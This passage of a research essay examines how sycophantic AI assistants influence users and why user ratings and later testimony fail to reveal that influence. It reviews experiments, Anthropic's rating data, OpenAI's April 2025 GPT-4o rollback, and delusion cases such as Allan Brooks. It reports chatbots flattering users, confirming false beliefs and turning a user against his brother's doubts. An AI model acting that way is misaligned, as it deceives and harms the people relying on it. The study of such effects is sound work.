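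These experiments had no neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared being told "you were right" with being told "you were wrong". We can't tell how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. It is also unclear, as in Ruth's case, whether the people with real conflicts should have apologised, because nobody else had judged who was at fault.

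Participants rated the replies after reading them, when the replies might already have persuaded them. Someone who has just been convinced she was right has a reason to think well of the reply that told her so. Carroll and colleagues' "final reward" likewise lets the person who has been influenced judge the influence.

Participants' other comments were no better at revealing the flattery's influence. Many described the flattering assistant as "objective" or "fair". In an earlier version of the paper, which covered two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants described the critical assistant this way about as often. In the second experiment with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and told others that an AI had written the same reply. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but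 flattery affected both groups' judgement of the conflict about equally, so a user who says she doesn't trust an assistant may still have been influenced by it.

### Three weeks of affirmation

Ruth's idea of a good brother changed over months, though a single conversation can change someone's view of one quarrel. The closest experimental test of a change like hers is *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 people. The researchers compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. To keep it neutral, they used a language model to remove any affirming language from its replies.

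In the first of three short studies, people said that understanding and recognition mattered much more when they talked to someone close than when they talked to an AI. In the second, people rated the flattering assistant higher than the neutral one for understanding and recognition, but no higher for practical advice. In the third, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an assistant and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering assistant expected that feeling understood by that person would take slightly more effort, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

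In the main three-week trial, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be acting unwisely and uncritical support could do harm.

| Outcome | Flattering assistant compared with neutral one |
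|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower: 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Preference for close people over the AI as a source of advice | Weaker by 0.37 points out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference |

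Users of both assistants felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although neither assistant remembered earlier conversations. Users of the flattering assistant felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew faster.

A moving standard of comparison would produce this lower satisfaction. If people come to expect the easy understanding an assistant gives them, they will rate the same social life lower. But the difference was small, at 0.19 points or about a fifth of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the neutral assistant would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistants had the same effect.

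Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, which the researchers had registered in advance but not as one of their four main outcomes. Studies that look at many secondary outcomes are likely to find some differences by chance, so another trial should test the difference in satisfaction as a main hypothesis. Of the four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from people or AI differed clearly between the two groups.

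One of the null results is some evidence against the idea of a moving standard. If the flattering assistant had raised its users' standard for feeling understood, they should have said that other people understood them less well. Their average rating was slightly lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The social interactions may also have got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues think that people's perceptions changed rather than their behaviour, because they spent as much time with others as before. But time spent does not show how the conversations went. The flattering assistant's advice was more self-centred and less considerate of others, and its users were more intent on following it. Someone who acted on this advice might see her friends just as often but quarrel with them more, and her report of lower satisfaction would then be accurate.

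The researchers tested another explanation, that flattery makes people think worse of those they are in conflict with. In an extra study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is some evidence against a change like Ruth's, but she had far more than one conversation.

### What the mediation analysis can show

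Ibrahim and colleagues also investigated why satisfaction was lower using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. It multiplies the treatment's effect on that variable by the strength of the variable's association with the outcome among people who had the same treatment.

Here the intermediate variable was the gap between how well people felt understood by other humans and by the AI. The gap was 0.56 points with the neutral assistant and 0.13 with the flattering one. In the analysis, this 0.43-point difference accounted for 0.079 points of the fall in satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.135), or 41% of the total. This implies that each point of the gap went with about 0.18 points of satisfaction. The remaining 0.11 points were no longer statistically significant, but they may not be zero.

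Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction fell because of how close the AI came to the people in users' lives in making them feel understood. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the fall on its own. This pattern would be expected if the assistant had become part of users' standard of comparison.

But the same numbers could arise even if people never compared their friends with the AI. Suppose people's satisfaction depends only on how well their friends understand them. In every group, a larger gap would then be associated with higher satisfaction, because people with understanding friends would have both. The flattering assistant would narrow the gap by making people feel more understood by the AI. Multiplying these two relationships, as the analysis does, would make it appear that the narrower gap had reduced satisfaction, even though feeling understood by the AI had affected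 nobody's satisfaction. The mediation analysis is therefore weaker evidence for a moving standard than the difference in satisfaction between the randomly assigned groups.

### Lower approval without fewer changes of opinion

An assistant can also earn higher ratings without changing more opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to change its position only for a good reason. The baseline version had no special instructions. The mildly sycophantic version had instructions to agree first and raise concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic one had instructions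 never to contradict the user. The researchers measured accuracy separately, in an automated test that repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer.

| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions that changed the user's opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
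| Discussions that strengthened the user's opinion | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
| Discussions that reduced the user's confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

Users were less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, rating it 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. They also found it less respectful. But people changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to, so differences in approval do not by themselves show that some versions influenced users more than others.

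Users also gave the strongly sycophantic version about the same ratings as the baseline, although it was far less accurate under pressure. They had little chance to notice this, since the policy questions had no agreed right answers. The objective version's low ratings may also have come from its manner, since the researchers had told it to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, and had told both sycophantic versions to be warm. Naveed and Fain point out that they cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results do not show whether users would knowingly prefer wrong answers.

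The similar rates of opinion change are weak evidence that flattery had no influence. A flattering assistant tends to support what the user already thinks, so it may keep her opinion where it is or strengthen it. The objective version strengthened opinions less often than the others, and its users were more likely to lose confidence than baseline users, though the overall differences in loss of confidence fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Users of the objective version also moved further towards disagreeing with the proposals than baseline users did. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed moderate differences, and it had no group without an assistant to show how often opinions change anyway.

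The topics may partly explain the contrast with Cheng and colleagues' results, in which participants changed their judgements considerably after one exchange. People have more to gain from hearing that they behaved well in a quarrel than from hearing that they are right about plastic bags.

### Three explanations of high ratings

A flattering assistant's high ratings could have several causes, and each has different implications for how far a company should trust them.

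Users may simply like validation. Ruth's thumbs-up would then be a valid report that she enjoyed a reply, but poor evidence that the advice was good. Or the assistant may have changed her standards, so that she now values affirmation more than she did in January. Her rating would then partly reflect the assistant's influence on her. Or she may know that the assistant is less accurate than a blunter one and prefer it anyway, as someone might call a kind friend instead of a candid one after a bad day. A company would have more reason to respect that choice, even if it was bad for her family.

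The evidence that users like validation is the strongest. Cheng and colleagues found higher ratings after a single exchange, which leaves little time for a lasting change in standards. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, users of the flattering assistant rated their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral one. The only session rating that rose over the three weeks was feeling understood. If users' standards had moved strongly towards affirmation, helpfulness ratings should have risen too.

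The last of the five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some support to the idea that people knowingly trade objectivity for comfort. The researchers had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, for three exchanges each, and choose which to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Some people may therefore have made the trade. But people who chose the flattering assistant were about as likely as the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so many of them may not have thought they were giving anything up. Cheng and colleagues' participants even trusted the flattering assistant's competence more, which is the opposite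 of what we would expect if they were knowingly making the trade.

For moved standards, the main evidence is still the small fall in social satisfaction, which worse social interactions could also explain.

### A design that could tell them apart

An experiment would first have to separate what people liked beforehand from what the assistant taught them to like. To do this, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, only those who had chosen the AI clearly rated it above the human. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had chosen the AI. Part of the AI's advantage in people's ratings therefore came from preferences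 they already had.

The conversation also affected later choices. Of the people assigned to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. The effect appeared even among people who had first asked for a human. But they also found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so they may have applied the same standards to new information rather than changed their standards. In a further 28-day study of 981 people, Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations with ChatGPT moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

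A better test would also have people judge something that stays the same. Before the experiment, everyone could rate written conversations between people they don't know, in which one friend responds to another's problem with either affirmation or candid criticism. They would also choose between a flattering and a candid assistant and say which they thought was more accurate. Researchers would then randomly assign them, regardless of their choice, to use one of the two assistants or neither for several weeks. The assistants would be equally warm and differ only in how readily they agreed. Afterwards, everyone would rate the same conversations again and choose between the assistants twice, before and after seeing how accurate each had been.

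| Explanation | Ratings of the written conversations | Which assistant users think is more accurate | Choice after seeing the accuracy records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users like validation | Change equally in all groups | Often the flattering one | Some switch to the candid one, equally in all groups |
| Users' standards have moved | Shift towards affirming friends, mainly after weeks of flattery | Could be either | More people stay with the flattering one if they have used it |
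| Users knowingly trade accuracy for comfort | Change equally in all groups | The candid one | Most stay with the flattering one |

The written conversations stay the same, so a change in how people rate them could not come from friends behaving worse, as it could in the three-week trial. People who had only become stricter in using the scale would give lower ratings to affirming and candid friends alike. If someone's standard had changed as Ruth's did, they would lower their ratings of only the candid friends.

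More than one explanation may be true of the same person, so the experiment would estimate how much each contributes. It should also record enjoyment separately from the wish to return. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,534 people. Over four weeks with an AI that sought a relationship with its users, there were signs that enjoyment declined while the wish to continue persisted. The conversations brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health. Someone like Ruth could therefore come back every evening while enjoying the conversations less than she used to, and a company would be wrong to count her visits as approval.

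## Ratings, complaints and later testimony from real users

Users of a commercial assistant decide whether to rate a reply, complain about it, or tell a journalist months later how the assistant affected them, whereas participants in an experiment rate an assistant because researchers ask them to. Nobody assigns these users to an assistant at random, so their reports are weaker evidence about causes. But some of them have used the assistant for months on matters they care about, and a few have described the experience after abandoning beliefs it led them to adopt.

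### Half a million rated conversations

When a Claude user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the conversation with the rating and keeps it longer than most conversations. Besides their December 2025 sample, Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. They again used a language model to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and then to look for signs that this had happened.

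| Group of conversations | What the language model looked for | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for distortion | Behaviour such as confirming a conspiracy theory or making the user's decisions | Above average for beliefs, value judgements and actions |
| User seems to have adopted a false belief | Conviction, an action based on the belief, or regret | Above average |
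| User seems to have adopted a value judgement that was not her own | Adoption of the judgement and regret | Well below average |
| User seems to have acted against her values | An action prompted by the assistant and regret | Well below average |

Conversations with the potential for distortion had above-average ratings whatever the topic, so the result doesn't just reflect users rating talk about relationships more generously than help with computer code. Sharma and colleagues argue that the ratings would have been lower if users had noticed this potential and disliked it. However, nobody knows whether the same users would have rated a more careful reply even higher.

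### Ratings selected for regret

The low ratings in the last two rows seem to show that people recognise the harm once they have acted on an assistant's advice. Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that users tend to rate potentially disempowering exchanges poorly "when they appear to have taken actions based on the outputs".

To be classified in this group, a user had to have acted and also either expressed regret or resentment or recognised that the action did not reflect her own judgement or values. A user who has just written "it wasn't me" about a message the assistant drafted for her is likely to give a thumbs-down, while one who sent an equally uncharacteristic message and was pleased with it would be excluded. The group's low ratings therefore partly reflect how the researchers selected it.

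A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 users send messages that go against their values. Twenty of them say in the conversation that they regret it, and 30% of these give a thumbs-up. The other 80 express no regret, and 85% of them give a thumbs-up. Overall, 74 of the 100 users approve, but the method would find only the 20 who expressed regret and would put approval at 30%.

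The rule for false beliefs was looser, since any one of several signs was enough. These included regret at having believed the assistant, but also new conviction, even when users expressed it by thanking the assistant for opening their eyes. Grateful users tend to give high ratings, so this rule may have raised the group's ratings. In the December sample, most users with apparent false beliefs kept believing them, although some had lost money or damaged relationships by acting on them.

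Anthropic reports that users who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favourably. The groups that gave low ratings differed from these users mainly in their regret, which was a condition for inclusion in those groups. The comparison therefore doesn't show that acting on bad advice leads people to recognise that it was bad.

The data support the narrower conclusion that users who feel regret often express it through their ratings, while users who have adopted a false belief and still hold it tend to approve. Even this depends on whether the language model correctly judged which beliefs were false. It could recognise an invented medical fact, but if a user came to believe that an ex-partner secretly loved her, it had only her account to judge from.

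### Who rates, and when

People choose whether to rate a conversation, and they may be more likely to rate one that was notably good or bad. The average of 79.8% is therefore weak evidence of how satisfied Claude's users are in general.

A rating also covers only one conversation, and Sharma and colleagues could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. If Ruth talked to her assistant on 100 evenings, the company could have 100 conversations rated thumbs-up, and her change of mind about her brother might not be visible in any of them.

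Approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose, most sharply from about June 2025. A company that tracked only the approval rate would have missed this second increase.

Models may also have become better at coding, which would have given users less reason to give a thumbs-down and made personal conversations a larger share of the rated sample. Personal topics did become more common, but this cannot explain the whole rise in the potential for distortion, because it also increased within those topics. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, whether different people were giving ratings, or whether users had become more willing to discuss their troubles.

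### Whether the preference passes into training

The users' ratings would matter more if training taught assistants to produce the kind of conversation users rated highly. Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, which scores the assistant's replies by predicting which ones people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

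The researchers had a language model write 3,600 conversations in which a user invited the assistant to confirm a doubtful belief, pass moral judgement or make a decision for the user. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model was used to select the highest-scoring reply from sets of increasing size. Selecting from a larger set has a similar effect to training harder on the preference model's scores. If the preference model tended to score disempowering replies higher, they would make up a growing share of the selected replies as the sets got larger.

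The share of such conversations hardly changed. Claude's users seemed to like them, but the preference model did not favor them much, and it did not protect users from them either. A developer who used thumbs-up ratings directly as a reward might get a worse result, though this experiment did not test that.

One published example raises a doubt about what the researchers were measuring. A tired user has a report due at five o'clock, has not eaten by one, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells her to eat something, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The second also recommends eating and going back to the report, but adds that she knows her situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. The researchers count the first reply as supporting disempowerment, yet it gave her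 the help she had asked for.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader sometimes labelled replies with identical advice differently because of phrases such as "but you know best", and sometimes labelled similar replies differently for no apparent reason. The same doubt applies to the ratings from real users, since some of the conversations with potential for distortion may have received a thumbs-up because they were useful.

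### Four days in April 2025

The users in Sharma and colleagues' data rated individual conversations. In April 2025, after OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT users objected to the model as a whole.

Before the release, OpenAI had compared the old and new versions using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between side-by-side replies, and how much people used each version. These results favoured the update. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The expert testers who had reservations were mostly worried about the model's tone and style.

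OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users had complained almost immediately. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to one of them that the model "glazes too much", meaning it flatters. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user accused the model of manipulating people by calling them brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine.

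A model can do well in a trial and still provoke such complaints, because a trial measures average approval, while complaints come only from people who object. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. If one in 10,000 of them had complained, OpenAI would have had 50,000 complaints, even if most of the others preferred the new version.

This flattery was also unusually easy to notice. It increased within a day or two, so users could compare the model with the one they had used earlier that week. It affected many people at once, so they could share their experiences and see that the model praised everyone, which may make a compliment less convincing. Ruth had neither advantage, because her assistant agreed with her from the start and she discussed her family with it alone.

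The complaints are good evidence that the model flattered people and that some of them disliked it, but much weaker evidence that people can report influence that has worked on them. The forum user who wrote about manipulation was describing what the model did to users in general, and evidently did not believe that he or she was divine.

The restored version could still flatter users. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, began a conversation with ChatGPT on 6 May, eight days after the rollback started. ChatGPT led him to believe he had made a historic mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later applied the company's own safety tools to a section of the exchanges containing more than 200 messages. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and told him he was unique in 91%.

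Users in April may have objected mainly to how the new version differed from the old one. If so, restoring the old version would have satisfied them no matter how much it flattered them. But the model may not have been the only cause of the flattery Brooks received. ChatGPT had recently begun to remember users' earlier conversations, and OpenAI said that in some cases this memory made the effects of sycophancy worse.

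### Mourning for GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic. Milton reports that in the days before the change, members of a Reddit group for people with AI partners held virtual funerals for the partners they expected to lose. He calls the outrage over the new model the best evidence that OpenAI had made it less flattering.

Users' grief over losing GPT-4o is some evidence that they could perceive a difference, since they would hardly have grieved otherwise. It is also evidence that they had lost something they valued, which a company should take into account. But it does not show whether GPT-4o had been good for them, because people might grieve in the same way for a wise friend or for a companion who had gradually turned them against everyone else.

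The grief also does not show that GPT-4o made people want flattery, since some users may have wanted a warm and agreeable companion long before they tried one. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to know what these users wanted before they first used GPT-4o.

In April, people complained that the plainer assistant they were used to had become too flattering. When a plainer model replaced a flattering one in August, people who were used to the old model mourned it. If people come to value what they have, as von Weizsäcker assumes, we would expect both reactions regardless of which model serves people better. The two groups were probably different people. But a company that only counted objections would learn from both episodes that users dislike change, and it would not learn which change had harmed them.

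### How Allan Brooks found out

Brooks's complaint differs because ChatGPT had changed what he believed. His case is also unusually well documented. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times investigation syndicated in DT Next, is based on a transcript of more than 3,000 pages that he gave to journalists. According to Fortune (2025), the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours.

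Brooks first asked ChatGPT about pi after watching a video with his eight-year-old son. Within days, ChatGPT was telling him that his ideas about numbers that change over time were revolutionary. It then claimed that the two of them had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. Brooks had left school without graduating and could not follow the mathematics or the computer code, but he repeatedly looked for a second opinion.

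| Who judged the theory | What they had to go on | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, more than 50 times | The conversation so far | The theory was real and Brooks was not deluded |
| Four old friends | Screenshots of the conversation | Curiosity and enthusiasm |
| Security agencies and experts | Messages that ChatGPT had helped prepare | Almost complete silence |
| His older brother | A visit to his home | He should snap out of it |
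| Google's Gemini, first attempt | A leading question | If the theory worked, he was a genius |
| Google's Gemini, on 24 May | A neutral, hypothetical question in a new conversation | The chance that it was true was "approaching 0%" |

Most of these checks failed because they were not independent of ChatGPT. Brooks's friends saw its confident explanations and had no more mathematical training than he did. When he first consulted Gemini, he asked what it would mean if the theory worked rather than whether it worked.

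His brother independently concluded that Brooks was deluded, but Brooks took that judgement back to ChatGPT. It replied with a long message on why his brother thought so and why his brother was wrong, and offered to help write a simpler version of the story for his brother. Brooks began to play down his discovery in front of him. When experts didn't respond, ChatGPT said his findings were too serious for them to answer.

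Brooks had written to dozens of junior researchers about what he believed was a message from aliens. None of them answered, which puzzled him and eventually led him to ask Gemini about the theory. He started a new conversation and tried not to lead it. Gemini dismissed the theory, but he did not accept this at once. He spent half an hour passing each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT could no longer defend its claims and said they were false.

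The New York Times journalists gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of Brooks's conversation and asked them to continue it. After seeing fewer than 20 messages, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had done, so Gemini was not a better judge in general. A second assistant is therefore a useful check only if the user does not repeat the first one's account to it. That is hard for someone who believes the account, because she will describe her situation in its terms.

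### Other ways out

James, who lives in upstate New York, believed that ChatGPT was conscious and spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he still believed this when he came across an article about Brooks, and a few paragraphs in he recognised what had happened to him. Nobody had argued with him about whether ChatGPT was conscious. He saw a pattern in the article, and his private discovery looked much less special as one case among several.

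Milton describes two other men who gave up their delusions. Joe Alary spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that had convinced him he was close to a unified theory of physics. A stay in a psychiatric ward did not change his mind, and after the chatbot supported his doubts about his prescribed medicine, he refused to take it. He stopped believing when programmers he had hired opened his files and found only meaningless fragments of code. Tom Millar, who already had post-traumatic stress disorder, thought he was a visionary physicist. He also spent time in a psychiatric ward, and realized his theory was nonsense only after his wife left him.

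In all four cases, something from outside the conversation came before the user recognized the delusion. This does not show that outside contact usually works, since the delusions also persisted after contact with Brooks's brother, Alary's therapist and the hospital staff. Journalists can also interview only the people who came out of their delusions. Michigan Public's report includes relatives of people who have not, such as Dex, whose wife came to believe that she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He once hoped to reconnect with her but has given up.

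A user can also stop believing a chatbot's false claim without outside contact. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions a man who believed ChatGPT's assurance that he could jump from a tall building without falling, until he asked it further questions. But Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, and its answers only encouraged him to continue.

The evidence that convinced Brooks and Alary came from sources they had turned to themselves. Brooks had asked for a verdict, while Alary had hired the programmers to build an interface for his companion. In both cases, the evidence concerned something others could check: whether a theory of encryption broke codes, or whether a file contained a working program. The chatbots had changed what the two men believed about the world, but the men still wanted their discoveries to be true. Their horror at learning that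 the discoveries were false came from standards they had held all along.

Ruth would find it harder to get such an answer. A new assistant without access to her earlier conversations might be more cautious about her brother. It could tell her that missing one birthday is not abuse, but it could not refute her view that a good brother affirms his sister's feelings, because no experiment would show that view to be false. People whose standards have changed are therefore likely to be missing from these case reports, even if there are many such people.

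### What former believers can establish

Later testimony is stronger evidence when someone can check it. Brooks says that ChatGPT repeatedly assured him he was sane, and the transcript confirms it. The transcript also protects against the kind of memory errors seen in Wolfe and Williams's experiments, since nobody has to rely on what Brooks now thinks he believed on 10 May. Testimony from a former user who has deleted everything, as Alary did with his companion's files, cannot be checked this way.

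Brooks has less authority on why he was susceptible. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of the conversation and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use was significant, since cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks says he had smoked it for decades without trouble, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. ChatGPT, cannabis and lack of sleep may all have contributed, and we cannot tell from the transcript how those three weeks would have gone without any one of them.

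People's explanations may also depend on whom they meet afterwards. The Pulitzer Center describes a man called Jim, who had a psychotic episode after using a chatbot. For weeks he wondered whether it was a freak event connected with his own troubled history. Then he spoke to Étienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line, who said he knew of hundreds of similar cases. Jim told his mental health worker about this, and the worker agreed that his experience fitted a growing number of cases linked to chatbots.

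Jim may have been wrong about the cause of his illness until this conversation corrected him. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour with whatever causes seem plausible to them, and until he spoke to Brisson, Jim had no reason to think a chatbot was a plausible cause. But the same conversation could also have persuaded someone to blame a chatbot for an illness it had nothing to do with. Jim's change of mind is therefore not evidence, independent of Brisson's, that the chatbot was to blame.

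Accounts by former members of controlling religious groups raise the same difficulty. A former member who now sincerely says that the group manipulated her may have found the right word for what happened, or she may have adopted the view of the people who helped her leave.

The Human Line is a support group and campaign with about 200 members, some recovering from delusions and others worried about a relative. In its early days, members spent much of their time studying transcripts and learning how language models work, and the moderators put them in touch with journalists and researchers. Brooks helped found its online community and now works for the organisation full time. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. He and OpenAI therefore have opposing financial interests in how his experience is explained.

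The group does not seem to impose a single view. Dex, who moderates it, told Michigan Public that some people who have recently come out of a delusion still speak of their chatbot with reverence, which upsets members who have lost a wife or a parent to one. So people can stop believing what a chatbot told them and still be grateful to it. A survey that asked former believers only whether they had been wrong, or only whether they felt manipulated, would miss this.

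Researchers could find out how much the group influences its members' accounts by interviewing people when they first make contact and again some months later, and comparing them with people who recovered without joining. If members' opinions of the chatbot changed but their descriptions of what it wrote still matched the transcripts, the descriptions would remain useful evidence. If the descriptions also became less accurate, researchers would have to trust both the opinions and the descriptions less.

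It would be harder to find out how typical these people are. Brisson found his first cases by writing to about 25 people who had posted about such experiences on Reddit. Of the ten or so who replied, six described a death or a hospital admission. This shows that severe cases exist but not how common they are, because he had sought out people who reported such experiences. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people, though many of them may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

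Some complaints come from people whom the chatbot never influenced. One woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medicine and to stop listening to his parents. Hers was one of seven complaints to the agency alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. She still judged her son by the standards she had before he began talking to ChatGPT, and she did not have to notice a change in herself. But she could complain only because she could see his breakdown, whereas Ruth's mother might notice only that her daughter no longer visits.

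## Ways to collect reports the system has not shaped

Ruth's mother cannot report an influence she never saw, and Ruth does not want to. Researchers who plan ahead do not have to rely on either of them to complain. They can record people's views before those people use an assistant, keep a comparison group from using it, or question users again after a break. Several of these methods still depend on memories or standards that the assistant may have changed.

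### A record from before the first conversation

A baseline is a record of a person's views or preferences made before the system could influence them. On the day Ruth opened her account, she could have said how close she felt to her brother, how often she saw her mother and how far she trusted her own judgement. In June researchers would ask her the same questions and compare her answers. The comparison would not rely on her memory of her earlier views, which tends to shift towards her present ones.

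Few new users are untouched by AI, since many have already used another assistant. Researchers also have to guess in January what will matter by June, and a questionnaire about politics would not have covered Ruth's brother. Researchers should keep the answers from the assistant, because Williams and colleagues' models learned to pick out susceptible users from descriptions of their character.

Even a good baseline shows only that Ruth's answers changed, not why. The comparison is also valid only if a 7 means the same to her in June as it did in January.

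### When the scale changes

George Howard and his colleagues questioned that assumption in the 1970s, in research on education. According to *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer*, they pointed out that people rate themselves against an internal standard, and that a course or treatment can change both the person and the standard. The resulting change in how someone understands or uses a rating scale is called response shift, and it means their earlier and later answers can't be compared. *Back to the future* (2020) describes how people can understand more after a course but rate themselves lower, because they have revised their idea of what the subject involves.

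Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, applied the idea of response shift to illness and included three kinds of change. Suppose Ruth rates how close she is to her brother. She may now require more contact before she gives a 7, which is a change in her standard, or recalibration. She may give more weight to affirmation and less to reliability, which is a change in her values. Or she may have come to think that closeness means being agreed with, which is a change in her concept of closeness.

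A doctor assessing whether an operation worked might treat all three as errors to remove. But in a study of manipulation, a change in values or concepts may be the harm itself, so correcting for it would remove the effect the study is meant to detect.

Response shift seems to be common among patients. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies, found that ten reported evidence of recalibration. Many patients had lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment.

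Laboratories calibrate an instrument against a standard of known accuracy. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* notes that people who rate themselves have no such external standard. Researchers therefore need something else that stays fixed, and they have tried the person's past and descriptions of other people.

### Rating one's past self

In a then-test, people rate themselves as they are now, then use the same scale to rate how they think they were at the start. The method assumes that people apply the same standard to two ratings made within a few minutes of each other.

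Suppose Ruth rates her independence of judgement at 7 out of 10 in January and again in June. In June she also rates her January self, and gives a 9. Comparison with the January baseline shows no change, but the then-test shows a fall of 2 points. Perhaps she has become less independent but also lowered her standard for independence, so her score stayed the same. Or perhaps 7 was accurate in January, and she has since read that assistants make people dependent and concluded that she must have been more independent before.

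If her memory has instead drifted towards the present, she will rate her January self at 7, as she would if she had not changed. The then-test will show no change even if she has fallen by 2.

The then-test can also make a loss look like a gain. In June, Ruth may believe that her mother used to do her thinking for her, and so rate her January self at 4. The test would then show an improvement of 3. The then-test applies the later standard to both dates. A patient who has lived through an illness may well have a better standard than she started with, but after possible manipulation, the later standard is the one in doubt.

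*Retrospective Pretest* reports that people generally rate their past selves lower in retrospect than they did at the time, which makes training programmes look more effective. In 1979, Howard and his colleagues recommended adding the then-test, which asks people afterwards to rate their earlier selves, to an ordinary baseline, but some later evaluators have used it as a replacement. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* objects to this substitution. An AI company that asked users only in June how good their judgement was in January could get a favourable result with no January answer to check it against.

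### A question to test the memory

In *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (2010), McPhail and Haines added a third question to separate faulty memory from a changed standard. They studied 101 older patients in a Brisbane hospital, half of whom stayed for more than 38 days. Before going home, patients rated their current health, rated what their health had been on admission, and tried to recall the score they had given on admission.

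| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Average |
|---|---|
| Health on admission, rated at the time | 63.2 |
| Health on discharge | 72.5 |
| Health on admission, rated on discharge (then-test) | 45.7 |
| Score patients thought they had given on admission | 47.5 |

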